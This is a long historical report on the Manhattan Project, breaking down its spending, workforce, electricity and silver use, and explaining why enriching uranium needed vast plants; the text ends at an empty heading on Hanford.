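# Industrial and scientific costs of the Manhattan Project, and whether new weapons still wait on heavy industry

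## What did the Manhattan Project have to make?

The Manhattan Project was the programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, and by the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion. The project had three bombs ready by the summer of 1945. The first exploded in a test in New Mexico in July, and American aircraft dropped the other two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

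Most of the Manhattan Project's money and labour went into factories that made small quantities of two metals, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The physics was also indispensable, and popular accounts tend to treat the bomb as an achievement of physics. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes "a vast scientific programme and an even vaster industrial programme".

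### Fission, and why natural uranium will not do

Every atom has a small, heavy nucleus of protons and neutrons. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain very heavy atoms, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones and gives off energy, a process called fission. According to physicist Shoji Nagamiya's *The Atomic Bomb* (2026), splitting one uranium nucleus gives off nearly a hundred million times as much energy as burning one molecule of paper.

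A single nucleus is still far too small to matter. But each fission also releases neutrons, about 2.5 on average in uranium-235, and these can split further nuclei. If every neutron split another nucleus, one fission would cause two or three more, those would cause about six, and so on. This is a chain reaction. Ord estimates that it has to multiply a single fission by more than twenty powers of ten to be of any use. That takes about seventy doublings. Reactor operators hold the chain reaction steady, so that each fission causes just one more, while in a bomb it grows until the material blows apart.

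Whether a chain reaction can start in uranium depends on its isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. All uranium atoms have 92 protons. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, and only about 0.7%, or one atom in 140, is uranium-235, which has 143. Neutrons of any speed can split uranium-235, but only very energetic ones can split uranium-238. Uranium-238 tends to absorb the other neutrons that hit it, so a chain reaction can't sustain itself in a lump of natural uranium on its own.

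Natural uranium can still keep a reaction going if it sits in a large mass of a moderator, a substance such as graphite that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235. This makes a reactor possible, but the reaction is too slow for a weapon. Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, that the metal would blow itself apart before the reaction had gone very far, and would do little damage. A bomb therefore has to use fast neutrons, which requires material made almost entirely of atoms they can split.

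### The two routes

Two materials could power a bomb in the 1940s, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Both are fissile materials, meaning that their atoms can sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb. Uranium-235 occurs in nature only in a very dilute form, and plutonium-239 hardly occurs in nature at all.

Uranium-235 has to be separated from the uranium-238 around it. Raising its share above the natural 0.7% is called enrichment. The two isotopes are the same element and react in the same way, so chemistry cannot separate them. They differ only in mass, by three neutrons, or a little over 1%. Any method has to use that difference, and one pass through the apparatus usually achieves very little. By 1940 Alfred Nier, a physicist at the University of Minnesota, could already separate the isotopes with a laboratory instrument that bent a stream of charged atoms in a magnetic field. Gosling reports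 that one such instrument would have taken 27,000 years to collect a gram. The method worked in principle, and several others seemed to as well: letting uranium gas seep through a porous barrier, heating one side of a column of uranium fluid and cooling the other, or spinning the gas at high speed in a centrifuge. None of them had yet produced useful amounts of uranium-235.

The plutonium route makes use of uranium-238, which is otherwise a nuisance. When an atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within days into plutonium-239. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium is full of neutrons, so it makes plutonium as it runs. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified the new element in February 1941, and by May Seaborg had shown that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to undergo fission as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium,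 ordinary chemical methods can extract it. Some of the scientists thought this would be cheaper and simpler than separating isotopes. But fuel from a reactor is dangerously radioactive, so the chemistry had to be done by remote control behind thick concrete.

In May 1942 the scientists who advised the government on uranium considered three ways of enriching it, as well as a reactor for making plutonium. They could not tell which of the four would produce material for a bomb first, so they recommended pushing all of them towards production. The centrifuge, one of the enrichment methods, was dropped in November after vibration repeatedly caused parts of a model machine to fail.

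### From Berlin to Hiroshima

By then, less than four years had passed since the discovery of fission. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The news reached American physicists in January 1939. In October President Franklin Roosevelt, alerted by a letter from Albert Einstein, set up a committee on uranium. Its work led to the first government funding, $6,000, in February 1940.

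Progress was slow for the next two years. In *Manhattan Project*, first published in the Encyclopedia of the History of Science in 2019, the historian Alex Wellerstein puts all federal spending on fission research from 1939 to 1941 at around $15 million, which the Army later spent in six average days of 1944. A British report in July 1941 sped up the work. In it, a group of scientists codenamed the MAUD Committee concluded that a uranium-235 bomb using fast neutrons was feasible and might be ready in about two years. Until then, American reviews had discussed a bomb only in connection with slow neutrons.

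Vannevar Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Bush directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency for wartime science, and was the main link between the physicists and the White House. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to go beyond research and development without asking again. Roosevelt approved Bush's next report in January 1942, after the United States had entered the war.

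In June 1942 Roosevelt gave the job of building the plants to the Army's Corps of Engineers. The Corps set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August, with its first offices in New York, and on 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves in command of the whole project. Groves, an engineer rather than a physicist, had overseen the building of the Pentagon, and he treated time as scarcer than money. After the Army arrived, scientists, in Gosling's words, "played a supporting role in the construction enterprise".

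The work was hurried that winter. On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium that ran at half a watt. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December.

Construction in Tennessee began in February 1943, and researchers began arriving at the bomb laboratory in New Mexico in March. A pilot reactor started up in November 1943 and the first large one in September 1944. The laboratory received its first plutonium from the large reactors on 2 February 1945 and tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July. A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, a plutonium bomb struck Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 14 August. According to Wellerstein, no country since has built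 its first nuclear weapon faster.

### What each site was for

The project had several hundred sites, including more than two dozen universities, but three mattered most. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium; Hanford, Washington, made plutonium; and Los Alamos, New Mexico, turned both into bombs. Oak Ridge had four installations, which the accounts list separately.

| Installation | Purpose | Main contractors |
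|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, through porous barriers | Kellex designed it; Union Carbide ran it |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium electromagnetically, with very large magnets | Stone & Webster built it; Tennessee Eastman ran it |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | A slight first enrichment by thermal diffusion, using heat and cold | H. K. Ferguson built it |
| Clinton Laboratories (X-10), Oak Ridge | A pilot reactor and a pilot chemical plant for plutonium | DuPont built it; scientists from the University of Chicago ran it |
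| Hanford | Making plutonium in three large reactors and extracting it chemically | DuPont built and ran it |
| Los Alamos | Designing, testing and assembling the bombs | The University of California supplied staff and goods |

The three enrichment plants began as competing methods but were eventually run in series, with S-50 feeding K-25 and K-25 feeding Y-12. The Army chose Oak Ridge largely for its electricity, and Hanford for its isolation, its hydroelectric power and the cold water of the Columbia River. DuPont, still sensitive to accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, took the plutonium work for its costs plus one dollar.

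Los Alamos came closest to the popular picture of the project. In late 1942 Groves picked J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley with little management experience, as its director. But even at Los Alamos, theoretical physicists were a minority. Wellerstein counts roughly equal numbers of physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers among the staff, which had passed 2,500 by the end of the war.

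### Scientific and industrial costs

The usual source for dividing the project's spending between science and industry is a table in the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, which lists spending to the end of 1945 by main site or purpose. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, reprints it in *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. In this report, "scientific costs" means three lines of the table: Los Alamos, research and development, and Clinton Laboratories. "Industrial costs" means the spending on building, supplying and running the production sites. This covers K-25, Y-12, S-50 and Hanford, the headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge, the special operating materials, and the plants for heavy water, an alternative to graphite as a moderator. By these definitions, science accounts for about 9% of the spending, industry for about 89%, and government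 overhead for the remaining 2%.

The line between industrial and scientific costs is disputable, because the accounts record where the money was spent rather than what kind of work it paid for. Los Alamos counts entirely as a scientific cost, though the Army had to build a town there, on a mesa with one primitive road. Clinton Laboratories is even harder to classify. DuPont built it as a small version of a factory and used it to train for Hanford, but it also supplied the plutonium samples for some of Los Alamos's most important experiments.

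The plants needed research, and a good deal of it took place inside them. When the Army took over in 1942, the planners gave it about $54 million of the proposed budget for 1943 to cover "process development" as well as materials, engineering design and site selection. The civilian scientists kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. In November 1942, the project's leaders decided to skip the pilot stage for the main production plants, although the gaseous diffusion team had not yet produced any uranium-235. DuPont later restored the pilot stage for plutonium, at Clinton. The builders of Y-12 began work while Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, which had developed the electromagnetic method, was still changing the design, and the first units leaked, shorted out and had to shut down. Most people would count the work of finding out why a new machine fails as research,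 but at Y-12 it was paid for as part of the factory.

The table starts in 1942, so it also leaves out the science that came before the project. This includes the discovery of fission, the university work of 1939 and 1940 (which private foundations mostly paid for), and the forty years of atomic physics behind both.

Most of these doubts suggest that science's share was larger than 9%, but the plants still took most of the money. If a tenth of the industrial costs had really paid for research, the scientific share would double to about 18%, and the plants would still account for four fifths of the total. The proportions don't show whether the plants had to be so large, or whether people who understood the problem better could have built the bomb with much smaller plants or none at all.

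## Where did the money and the labour go?

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost $1,889.6 million, 63% of it spent on Oak Ridge. *The New World, 1939-1946* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962) splits each line of its cost table into plant costs, mainly construction, and operating costs. Wellerstein (2013) reprints this breakdown in *The price of the Manhattan Project*. The amounts below are in millions of wartime dollars.

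| Site or purpose | Total | Share | Plant cost | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | 512.2 | 27.1% | 458.3 | 53.9 |
| Y-12 (electromagnetic) | 477.6 | 25.3% | 300.6 | 177.0 |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and central utilities | 156.0 | 8.3% | 101.2 | 54.8 |
| Clinton Laboratories | 26.9 | 1.4% | 11.9 | 15.0 |
| S-50 (thermal diffusion) | 15.7 | 0.8% | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| *All of Oak Ridge* | *1,188.4* | *62.9%* | *882.7* | *305.7* |
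| Hanford | 390.1 | 20.6% | 339.7 | 50.4 |
| Special operating materials | 103.4 | 5.5% | 20.8 | 82.6 |
| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 3.9% | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 3.7% | 63.3 | 6.4 |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2.0% | 22.6 | 14.7 |
| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | 1.4% | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| **Total** | **1,889.6** | **100%** | **1,382.0** | **507.6** |

K-25 cost about seven times as much as Los Alamos. The headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge cost more than Los Alamos and the research and development line combined. The three enrichment plants took 53% of the money and Hanford took 21%, so uranium-235 cost far more than plutonium.

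Among the smaller costs, "special operating materials" covered raw materials for the whole project, mostly uranium, with some highly refined graphite and fluorine. The heavy water plants, another of the smaller costs, were meant to supply a backup moderator in case graphite worked badly in the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, so the project used little of their heavy water during the war.

### Moving the line between science and industry

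How much of this was science depends on which lines one counts, and there are several reasonable ways to do it.

| What is counted | $ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Science: Los Alamos alone | 74.1 | 3.9% |
| Science: Los Alamos, research and development | 143.7 | 7.6% |
| Science: the same plus Clinton Laboratories | 170.7 | 9.0% |
| Science: the same, without plant cost at the two laboratories | 121.6 | 6.4% |
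| Industry: K-25, Y-12, S-50 and Hanford alone | 1,395.6 | 73.9% |
| Industry: everything at Oak Ridge and Hanford | 1,578.5 | 83.5% |
| Industry: the same, without Clinton Laboratories | 1,551.5 | 82.1% |
| Industry: all industrial costs | 1,681.7 | 89.0% |

The lowest figure for science, 3.9%, is too low because it leaves out all research done away from Los Alamos. The 6.4% figure for science treats the town at Los Alamos and a pilot factory as construction, however the accounts classify them. That is defensible, though the scientists could hardly have worked without the buildings. The 73.9% figure for industry is also too low, because it excludes the uranium that went into the plants and the central utilities that served them.

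No choice of which cost lines to count as science comes close to making science the larger share. Science would reach a quarter of the total only if 18% of the industrial costs were actually research, and half only if 46% were.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, took much the same view. In 1945 testimony to Congress, which Wellerstein quotes, he deplored physicists' tendency to pretend they had done the job with their own hands. He said there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

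Wellerstein thinks secrecy is one reason the popular picture is so different. The Smyth Report, the US government's account released in August 1945, concentrated on physics because that was the least secret part. Physicists in many countries already knew about chain reactions and the basic ideas behind enrichment and reactors. The chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants were harder to work out, and the official accounts omitted them. Wellerstein's other explanation is that stories about brilliant people solving puzzles are more fun to tell than stories about putting up very large buildings.

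### Building the plants and running them

Plant cost made up 73% of the total and operating cost 27%. Hewlett and Anderson do not define the two terms, but Wellerstein guesses that "plant" covers construction and other one-off purchases, and "operations" covers day-to-day expenses such as wages and electricity. The individual lines mostly fit that reading. Plant cost was 89% of the bill at K-25 and 87% at Hanford, both huge installations that had not been running for long. It was only 20% for special operating materials, which the plants used up.

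Operating Y-12 cost $177 million, more than a third of the entire project's operating cost and over three times the cost of operating either K-25 or Hanford.

The entry for research and development looks wrong. It is listed as 91% plant cost, although research spending usually goes largely on salaries and supplies, and the two laboratories with their own lines are at 50% and 44%. A slip in copying that line is unlikely to have swapped its two amounts, because both columns add up to their printed totals, to the last thousand dollars, with the entry as it stands. The accountants may have treated the research as a start-up expense, since much of it served to design the plants. This is only a guess, though it would fit Wellerstein's reading of "plant cost". Swapping the amounts would lower plant cost from 73% of the project's total to 70% and leave the shares for science and industry unchanged.

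An average cost per bomb is misleading because most of the money paid for factories that could go on producing. Brookings counts four bombs, including one that the United States never used, and gets an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, or about $440 million in the dollars of the time. A fifth bomb would have cost far less, but it is hard to say how much less because, according to Wellerstein, nobody really kept track of that kind of information.

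### When the money was spent

Hewlett and Anderson also give the Army's monthly spending. The historian Stan Norris copied their figures in a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The quarterly totals, in millions of dollars, are below.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 14.9 | 46.1 | 114.7 | 168.9 | 344.6 |
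| 1944 | 185.6 | 260.8 | 256.2 | 236.8 | 939.4 |
| 1945 | 192.4 | 171.5 | 141.8 | 104.6 | 610.3 |

Monthly spending peaked in August 1944 at $111.4 million, or $3.6 million a day. July and September were both below $75 million, so the peak may partly reflect the timing of a few large payments. Apart from August, spending was roughly level from April to December 1944. By the end of July 1944, almost a year before the first test, the Army had spent half of what it would spend by the end of August 1945.

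The monthly series also shows why quoted totals differ. Spending came to $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, so a figure of $2.2 billion includes more than a year of peacetime spending. For the end of 1945, the series gives $1,910 million, about $21 million more than the table by site, but this 1% gap is too small to affect any of the shares. By any of these totals, the project cost several times the $400 million that Vannevar Bush had suggested to Roosevelt in December 1942, as Wellerstein (2013) points out in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*.

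Ord puts spending in 1944 at about 0.4% of that year's American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced, and the cost of the whole programme at about 0.75% of one year's GDP. Elsewhere in the same work, Ord writes that the programme at its peak used about a two-thousandth of GDP, or only 0.05%. This smaller figure seems to come from dividing one month's spending by a whole year's GDP. A full year of spending at the August 1944 rate would have come to a little over 0.5% of GDP.

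This was a lot for a single weapon, but the war cost far more. Ord puts American war spending at $296 billion, about 160 times the cost of the bomb, and calculates that the programme cost as much as nine days of the war. The armed forces spent $5.7 billion on tanks, $5.3 billion on clothing and $2.4 billion on ammunition for small arms. The B-29, the type of bomber that carried the atomic bombs, probably cost more too. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein multiplies 3,970 aircraft by about $640,000 each and gets roughly $2.5 billion, excluding development.

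Ord's breakdown of the costs includes 4% for bombers and training, which Hewlett and Anderson's does not, and that figure is almost certainly too high. It covers Project Silverplate, in which the Army Air Forces modified 46 B-29s to carry atomic bombs, trained the crews and supplied their base in the Pacific. Brookings puts the project's cost at $76 million in 1996 dollars, but Ord adds this to a total in wartime dollars. Brookings counts one wartime dollar as about $11.40 in 1996, so Silverplate cost about $6.7 million in wartime dollars, or 0.4% of the total.

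That is a small sum for 46 heavy bombers, probably because it leaves out the price of the aircraft. Adding them at $640,000 each raises the cost to about $36 million, still only 2%. Correcting the mistake lowers Ord's total from $1.83 billion to $1.76 billion and brings the shares for Oak Ridge and Hanford back up from 60% and 20% to about 63% and 21%.

### The workforce

The number of people employed by the project's contractors peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, 22 months after the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District. That was nearly one American in a thousand. The figure, which Wellerstein takes from a once-secret Army report on personnel, excludes several thousand soldiers.

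Most of these people were builders. According to the report, a volume of the Manhattan District's own history, the construction force reached about 90,000 in April 1944 and had fallen by about half by the end of the year. Some builders took jobs running the plants they had built. The number of people in operations and research kept rising until May 1945, when it reached almost 69,000. Oak Ridge needed many more operators than Hanford. Los Alamos had only a couple of thousand people and is barely visible on the Army's chart.

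The peak figure greatly understates how many people passed through the project. By the end of 1946 contractors had hired about 610,000 people, a number Wellerstein reads off a graph, and more than 560,000 had left. Many left because their work was finished, but many others resigned or lost their jobs while the work was well under way. Average turnover among construction workers at Hanford was 20% a month. At that rate, a contractor who wanted to keep 1,000 workers there for a year would have had to hire about 2,400 replacements. At Oak Ridge, turnover was 17% a month among construction workers and 6.6% among the people who ran the plants.

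At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one the contractor discharged. Of those who resigned, 26% said they were ill, 19% were moving elsewhere and 14% had found another job. Poor working conditions accounted for 13% and illness in the family for another 13%. Only 7% blamed the living conditions and 2% the wages. Most of the discharges were for chronic absence.

Workers may not have been frank about pay. Until August 1943 the builders at Hanford worked a 58-hour week. DuPont then cut it to 48 hours, against Groves's advice, and turnover rose sharply among electricians, steamfitters and other scarce trades. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week, after which fewer people left and recruitment picked up. The District's historians concluded that longer hours, which raised take-home pay, often did more good than interviewing workers who wanted to leave.

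Replacing these workers was difficult because the armed forces and the war industries wanted the same people. In June 1943, when Oak Ridge urgently needed about 300 labourers, government employment offices in six southern states began sending applicants there before offering them any other job. The District's history describes this as the first use of such a priority for labour. The authorities later extended the system to the whole country, and by the end of 1944 the project had priority over every other employer. When Oak Ridge and Hanford needed 2,500 electricians to finish construction, the War Department, the electricians' union and Groves arranged to borrow them from other employers for ninety days at a time. Officials could also overrule employers who refused to release machinists and toolmakers, even those doing urgent war work themselves.

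The figure of 610,000 hires is too high for the number of people it took to make the bombs, because it includes the sixteen months after the war. Wellerstein found that a replacement rate of about 17% a month across the whole project roughly reproduced the known total. Excluding everyone hired after August 1945 then left about 485,000 people. One reader objected that turnover probably rose after the Japanese surrender, which would make the wartime rate lower than the average. Wellerstein agreed that the rate varied widely, and reported that it reached about 42% for construction at Oak Ridge in November 1945.

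Another reason to treat 485,000 as an upper estimate is that it counts hires, and one person could be hired more than once. From August 1943 the District ran offices that interviewed people who were leaving and tried to place them with another contractor at the same site. Anyone who accepted was presumably counted twice.

Ord avoids this problem by estimating the total labour from the Army's employment chart. Ord's estimate is about 220,000 person-years, two thirds of them in construction. With 485,000 hires, the average person stayed between five and six months.

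The District's strike records offer a rough check on Ord's figure. Builders lost 343,157 hours to strikes at Oak Ridge, or 0.15% of their potential working time, and 14,699 hours at Hanford, or 0.012%. These percentages imply about 350 million hours of construction work at the two sites, which is between 130,000 and 146,000 person-years at 48 to 54 hours a week for 50 weeks a year. Two thirds of Ord's total is 147,000. The match is partly luck, because the strike records run to the end of 1946 and this calculation leaves out the smaller sites, but Ord's estimate is probably about right.

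A good part of the project's money must have gone on equipment, materials and the contractors' other expenses rather than wages. Dividing $1.75 billion by 220,000 person-years gives about $8,000 for each year of work. The District needed special permission from Groves and the Under Secretary of War to pay anyone more than $9,000 a year, so the ordinary labourers and operators who made up most of the workforce must have earned much less than $8,000.

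### How many scientists?

Nobody took a careful count of the scientists. The best available estimate, which the Atomic Heritage Foundation, an American history organisation, gave to Ord, is 6,000 to 10,000 over the whole project. The Foundation thought that between a third and a half of them were at Los Alamos, which would be 2,000 to 3,000 people on the lower estimate and 3,300 to 5,000 on the higher one. The staff of Los Alamos had only just passed 2,500 by the end of the war, so the lower estimate looks more likely, unless the higher one includes many who left before the war ended.

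Some of the scientists and technicians were soldiers. By the time of the Hiroshima bombing, the Manhattan District had selected more than 3,600 men with scientific or technical training for military posts in the project. It is unclear how many of them the Foundation's estimate includes.

Scientists were between 1% and 2% of the 485,000 people who, by Wellerstein's figure, worked on the project. But many of the builders left within months, while scientists probably stayed longer. If the average scientist worked on the project for two years, scientists did 5% to 9% of the total work, close to their share of the money.

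Scientists cost little compared with factories, but they were hard to replace. Ord distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress made by talented individuals, from "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. No amount of money could have produced many more scientists during the war, and radar and other wartime projects competed for the same people. The United States had more of them than other countries partly because it had many well-funded universities, and partly because Hitler had driven many Jewish scientists out of Europe.

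The Army knew that the scientists were hard to replace. According to the District's history, scientists often asked for higher salaries than the District thought justified, and the District paid because the project could not succeed without them. Officials also had to ask draft boards to exempt young scientists and technicians from military service. Labourers were scarce too, but employment offices could find more by widening the search to another state.

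### Electricity and silver

Two of the plants' largest needs do not show up clearly in the accounts. One is electricity, and a widely repeated figure for it is badly wrong. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, wrote in a 1987 autobiography that Oak Ridge consumed almost one seventh of all electricity generated in the United States. The National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*, a sign for visitors, repeats the claim. The physicist Cameron Reed pointed out in *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error* that several editions of a Department of Energy history repeat it too.

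Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* uses official records to work out Oak Ridge's actual share of US electricity. Oak Ridge's use peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours, or about 0.9% of the roughly 22,700 million the country generated in an average month from 1943 to 1945.

Nichols's figure is also physically impossible. One seventh of the national supply would have been an average of about 4,400 megawatts. The power lines at Oak Ridge could deliver 310 megawatts, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that supplied the site, had a total capacity of only 2,507 megawatts. Reed suspects Nichols was thinking of the TVA rather than the whole country. The 310 megawatts was about an eighth of the agency's capacity.

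Even 0.9% of the national electricity supply was a huge amount for one site, and Y-12 used most of it. Between November 1943 and the end of July 1945, Y-12 used about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours, which Reed estimates was about a hundred times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb.

Y-12 also needed a large amount of metal to carry the current through its magnets. Copper was the usual choice, but it was scarce during the war, so the Army borrowed silver from the US Treasury. According to Reed's *Bullion to B-fields*, contractors melted down more than 14,000 tons of silver bars between October 1942 and September 1944 and cast the metal into coils and conductors. Reed calculated that the silver would have made a cube 35 feet (almost 11 metres) on each side, according to Inside Science, a news service of the American Institute of Physics.

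Groves was determined to return all the silver, and had workers scrub everything it had touched so as not to lose any shavings. Most of it went back soon after Y-12's wartime machines shut down. About 2,000 tons stayed behind as spare material, according to Y-12's *Ivory (soap) Flakes and historic artifacts*, a local history. The Treasury asked for it every year, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the plants, always replied that Y-12 needed it for its work. The last 67 tons remained in use until 1970, in magnets that separated isotopes for medical research.

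The cost table omits the silver's value because the silver was a loan. Y-12's short film *Our Hidden Past* puts the loan at 14,700 tons, worth $600 million, which is more than all of Y-12 appears to have cost. If the Army had bought the silver at that price, Y-12 would have cost more than $1 billion, and scientific costs would have made up less than 7% of the project's total instead of 9%.

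## Why did making the explosive material take such large plants?

The silver, the electricity and most of the money went to separating two isotopes that differ by only about 1.3% in mass. Chemistry is still a poor way to separate them. Scott Kemp, who teaches nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told students in 2025 that Japanese engineers had once started building a chemical enrichment plant. Each step in such a plant separates so little that the plant takes years to reach steady operation. The wartime engineers had to use the difference in mass instead, which nobody had ever done on a large scale, least of all with heavy elements (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*).

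The scientists knew this would be expensive, but they badly underestimated the cost. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million, Gosling reports. By the end of 1945, the three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge had cost about $1 billion.

### How little one pass achieves

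Gaseous diffusion shows the difficulty best, because it can be understood with school physics. The molecules of a gas keep colliding and sharing their energy, so light and heavy ones have the same energy on average. The light ones must therefore move slightly faster, so they hit a porous barrier slightly more often and slightly more of them get through.

The energy of a moving molecule is ½mv², so at equal energy its speed is proportional to 1/√m. Uranium is a metal, and chemists turn it into a gas by combining each atom with six atoms of fluorine. The resulting molecules have a mass of 349 units with uranium-235 and 352 with uranium-238. The ratio of their speeds is

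√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

One pass through a perfect barrier can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. For natural uranium, that would increase the number of uranium-235 atoms in every million from about 7,100 to about 7,130.

The gains compound like interest, and at 0.43% a pass it takes about 160 passes to double the ratio. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 to about 140 of uranium-238, while uranium enriched to 90% has nine to one. The ratio has to rise about 1,260 times, which is a little over ten doublings:

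1.0043ⁿ ≈ 1,260, so n ≈ 1,660 passes

A real plant needs more passes. The gain is 0.43% only for the first trace of gas through the barrier, because the gas left behind contains a shrinking share of light molecules. If half the gas goes through, the average gain falls to about 0.3% and the number of passes rises to about 2,400. Kemp's lecture gives a figure of about 1,000 steps for a bomb, which is too few to reach 90% enrichment even with a perfect barrier.

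There are many steps, and each one has to handle a great deal of gas. The gas that fails to get through a barrier still contains most of its uranium-235, so the operators send it back to an earlier step, and the pumps move the same uranium many times. Most of the work is in the early steps, where the uranium is still nearly natural and there is the most gas to move. Even if nothing went to waste, a kilogram of uranium-235 would have to come from 140 kilograms of natural uranium. Once the share of uranium-235 has doubled to 1.4%, the same kilogram is spread through only 70 kilograms of uranium, and at 50% it is spread through two.

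The plants also had to be large enough to make enough material during the war, and estimates of how much a bomb needed kept rising. In 1942 Oppenheimer's group of theorists at Berkeley concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much fissile material as they had thought six months earlier. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned from Los Alamos that the requirement was three times the earlier estimates. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12.

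### The three uranium plants

K-25 was a very long chain of diffusion steps. Uranium gas went in, and two streams came out, one richer in uranium-235 and one poorer. The 1943 design had fifty four-storey buildings joined in a U half a mile long and 1,000 feet wide. The finished plant covered nearly 43 acres, and 12,000 people operated it. The contractors built a power station next to it that became the largest steam-electric plant in the world.

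Construction made up 89% of K-25's cost, partly because the plant started late, but also because gaseous diffusion requires most of the money up front. James Conant, a chemist and Bush's deputy for the uranium work, realised in 1942 that the method would yield no enriched uranium until the whole plant was running. A diffusion plant also holds so much gas that changing the enrichment level of its output takes about a year, according to Kemp.

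Y-12's machines gave individual uranium atoms an electric charge and sent them through a magnetic field, which bent the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes landed in different containers. One pass through a machine enriched the uranium far more than one pass through a diffusion barrier. By the end of February 1944, the first stage of Y-12 had produced about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12%. A diffusion plant would need nearly 700 steps to reach that level, even with perfect barriers.

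Y-12 had to be large because each machine could handle so little material. The early plans called for 2,000 pairs of sources and collectors to separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, or a twentieth of a gram for each pair. Even that rate was about 500,000 times faster than that of Nier's laboratory instrument of 1940. Making more required more machines or more beams in each one, and Lawrence kept persuading Groves to add both. The engineers arranged the machines in ovals called racetracks. Each of the first racetracks was 122 feet long and held 96 vacuum tanks. A second set of smaller tanks further enriched the product of the first.

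All these machines needed constant attention, so operators worked in three shifts around the clock, each watching two control panels. Many were young women from the high schools of East Tennessee, and others had been clerks or waitresses, for whom 75 cents an hour was an unheard-of wage. By the spring of 1945 Y-12 needed almost 22,000 workers, nearly twice as many as K-25. Construction still made up 63% of Y-12's cost, but only because the plant had not been running for long. It cost about $12 million a month to run, according to estimates from the time, so two years of operation would have cost nearly as much as building it. K-25 cost about $6 million a month to run, and its operating costs would have taken more than six years to match the cost of construction.

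S-50 used heat to separate the isotopes. It had 2,142 tall columns, each with uranium fluid between a hot surface and a cold one. The lighter isotope tends to gather on the hot side, where the rising current carries it towards the top. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had developed the method independently of the Army's project and was building a plant of 100 columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. The method could enrich uranium only slightly, and it needed a steady supply of high-pressure steam. Groves could get S-50 quickly because K-25's power station was almost finished and K-25 was not yet ready to use it. S-50 cost $15.7 million, 68% of it for construction, but that total presumably leaves out the power station and so understates the plant's full cost.

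### Why the plants worked better in series

The managers at first expected gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic method each to produce bomb material on its own. In late summer 1943 they decided that K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, should enrich uranium only to about 50% and send it to Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, for further enrichment. This let them leave out the upper part of the diffusion chain, which was the most troublesome. In the spring of 1944, when it became clear that K-25 would at first reach much less than 50%, Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that Abelson's method, later used at S-50, could supply slightly enriched uranium in the meantime. By Gosling's account, the managers had decided to use one plant to feed another about eight months before this suggestion. Ord's statement that the Americans realised the value of chaining the methods together "very late in the war"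 is therefore true of S-50 but not of the earlier decision to link K-25 and Y-12.

This arrangement brought a large gain because a Y-12 machine could handle only a certain number of atoms a day, whatever they were. Natural uranium contains seven uranium-235 atoms in every thousand. Uranium enriched to 1.4% contains fourteen, so a machine fed with it could collect twice as much uranium-235 with the same magnets, electricity and staff. Enriching the feed by a few percent could save Groves from building whole new racetracks.

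Each method was also best at a different stage. Thermal diffusion was efficient for the first slight enrichment but could never have enriched uranium enough for a bomb. Gaseous diffusion could handle the huge quantities of gas in the middle stage. The electromagnetic method was the most expensive per unit of enrichment, but it worked well at high purity, when much less uranium was left to process.

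### Hanford

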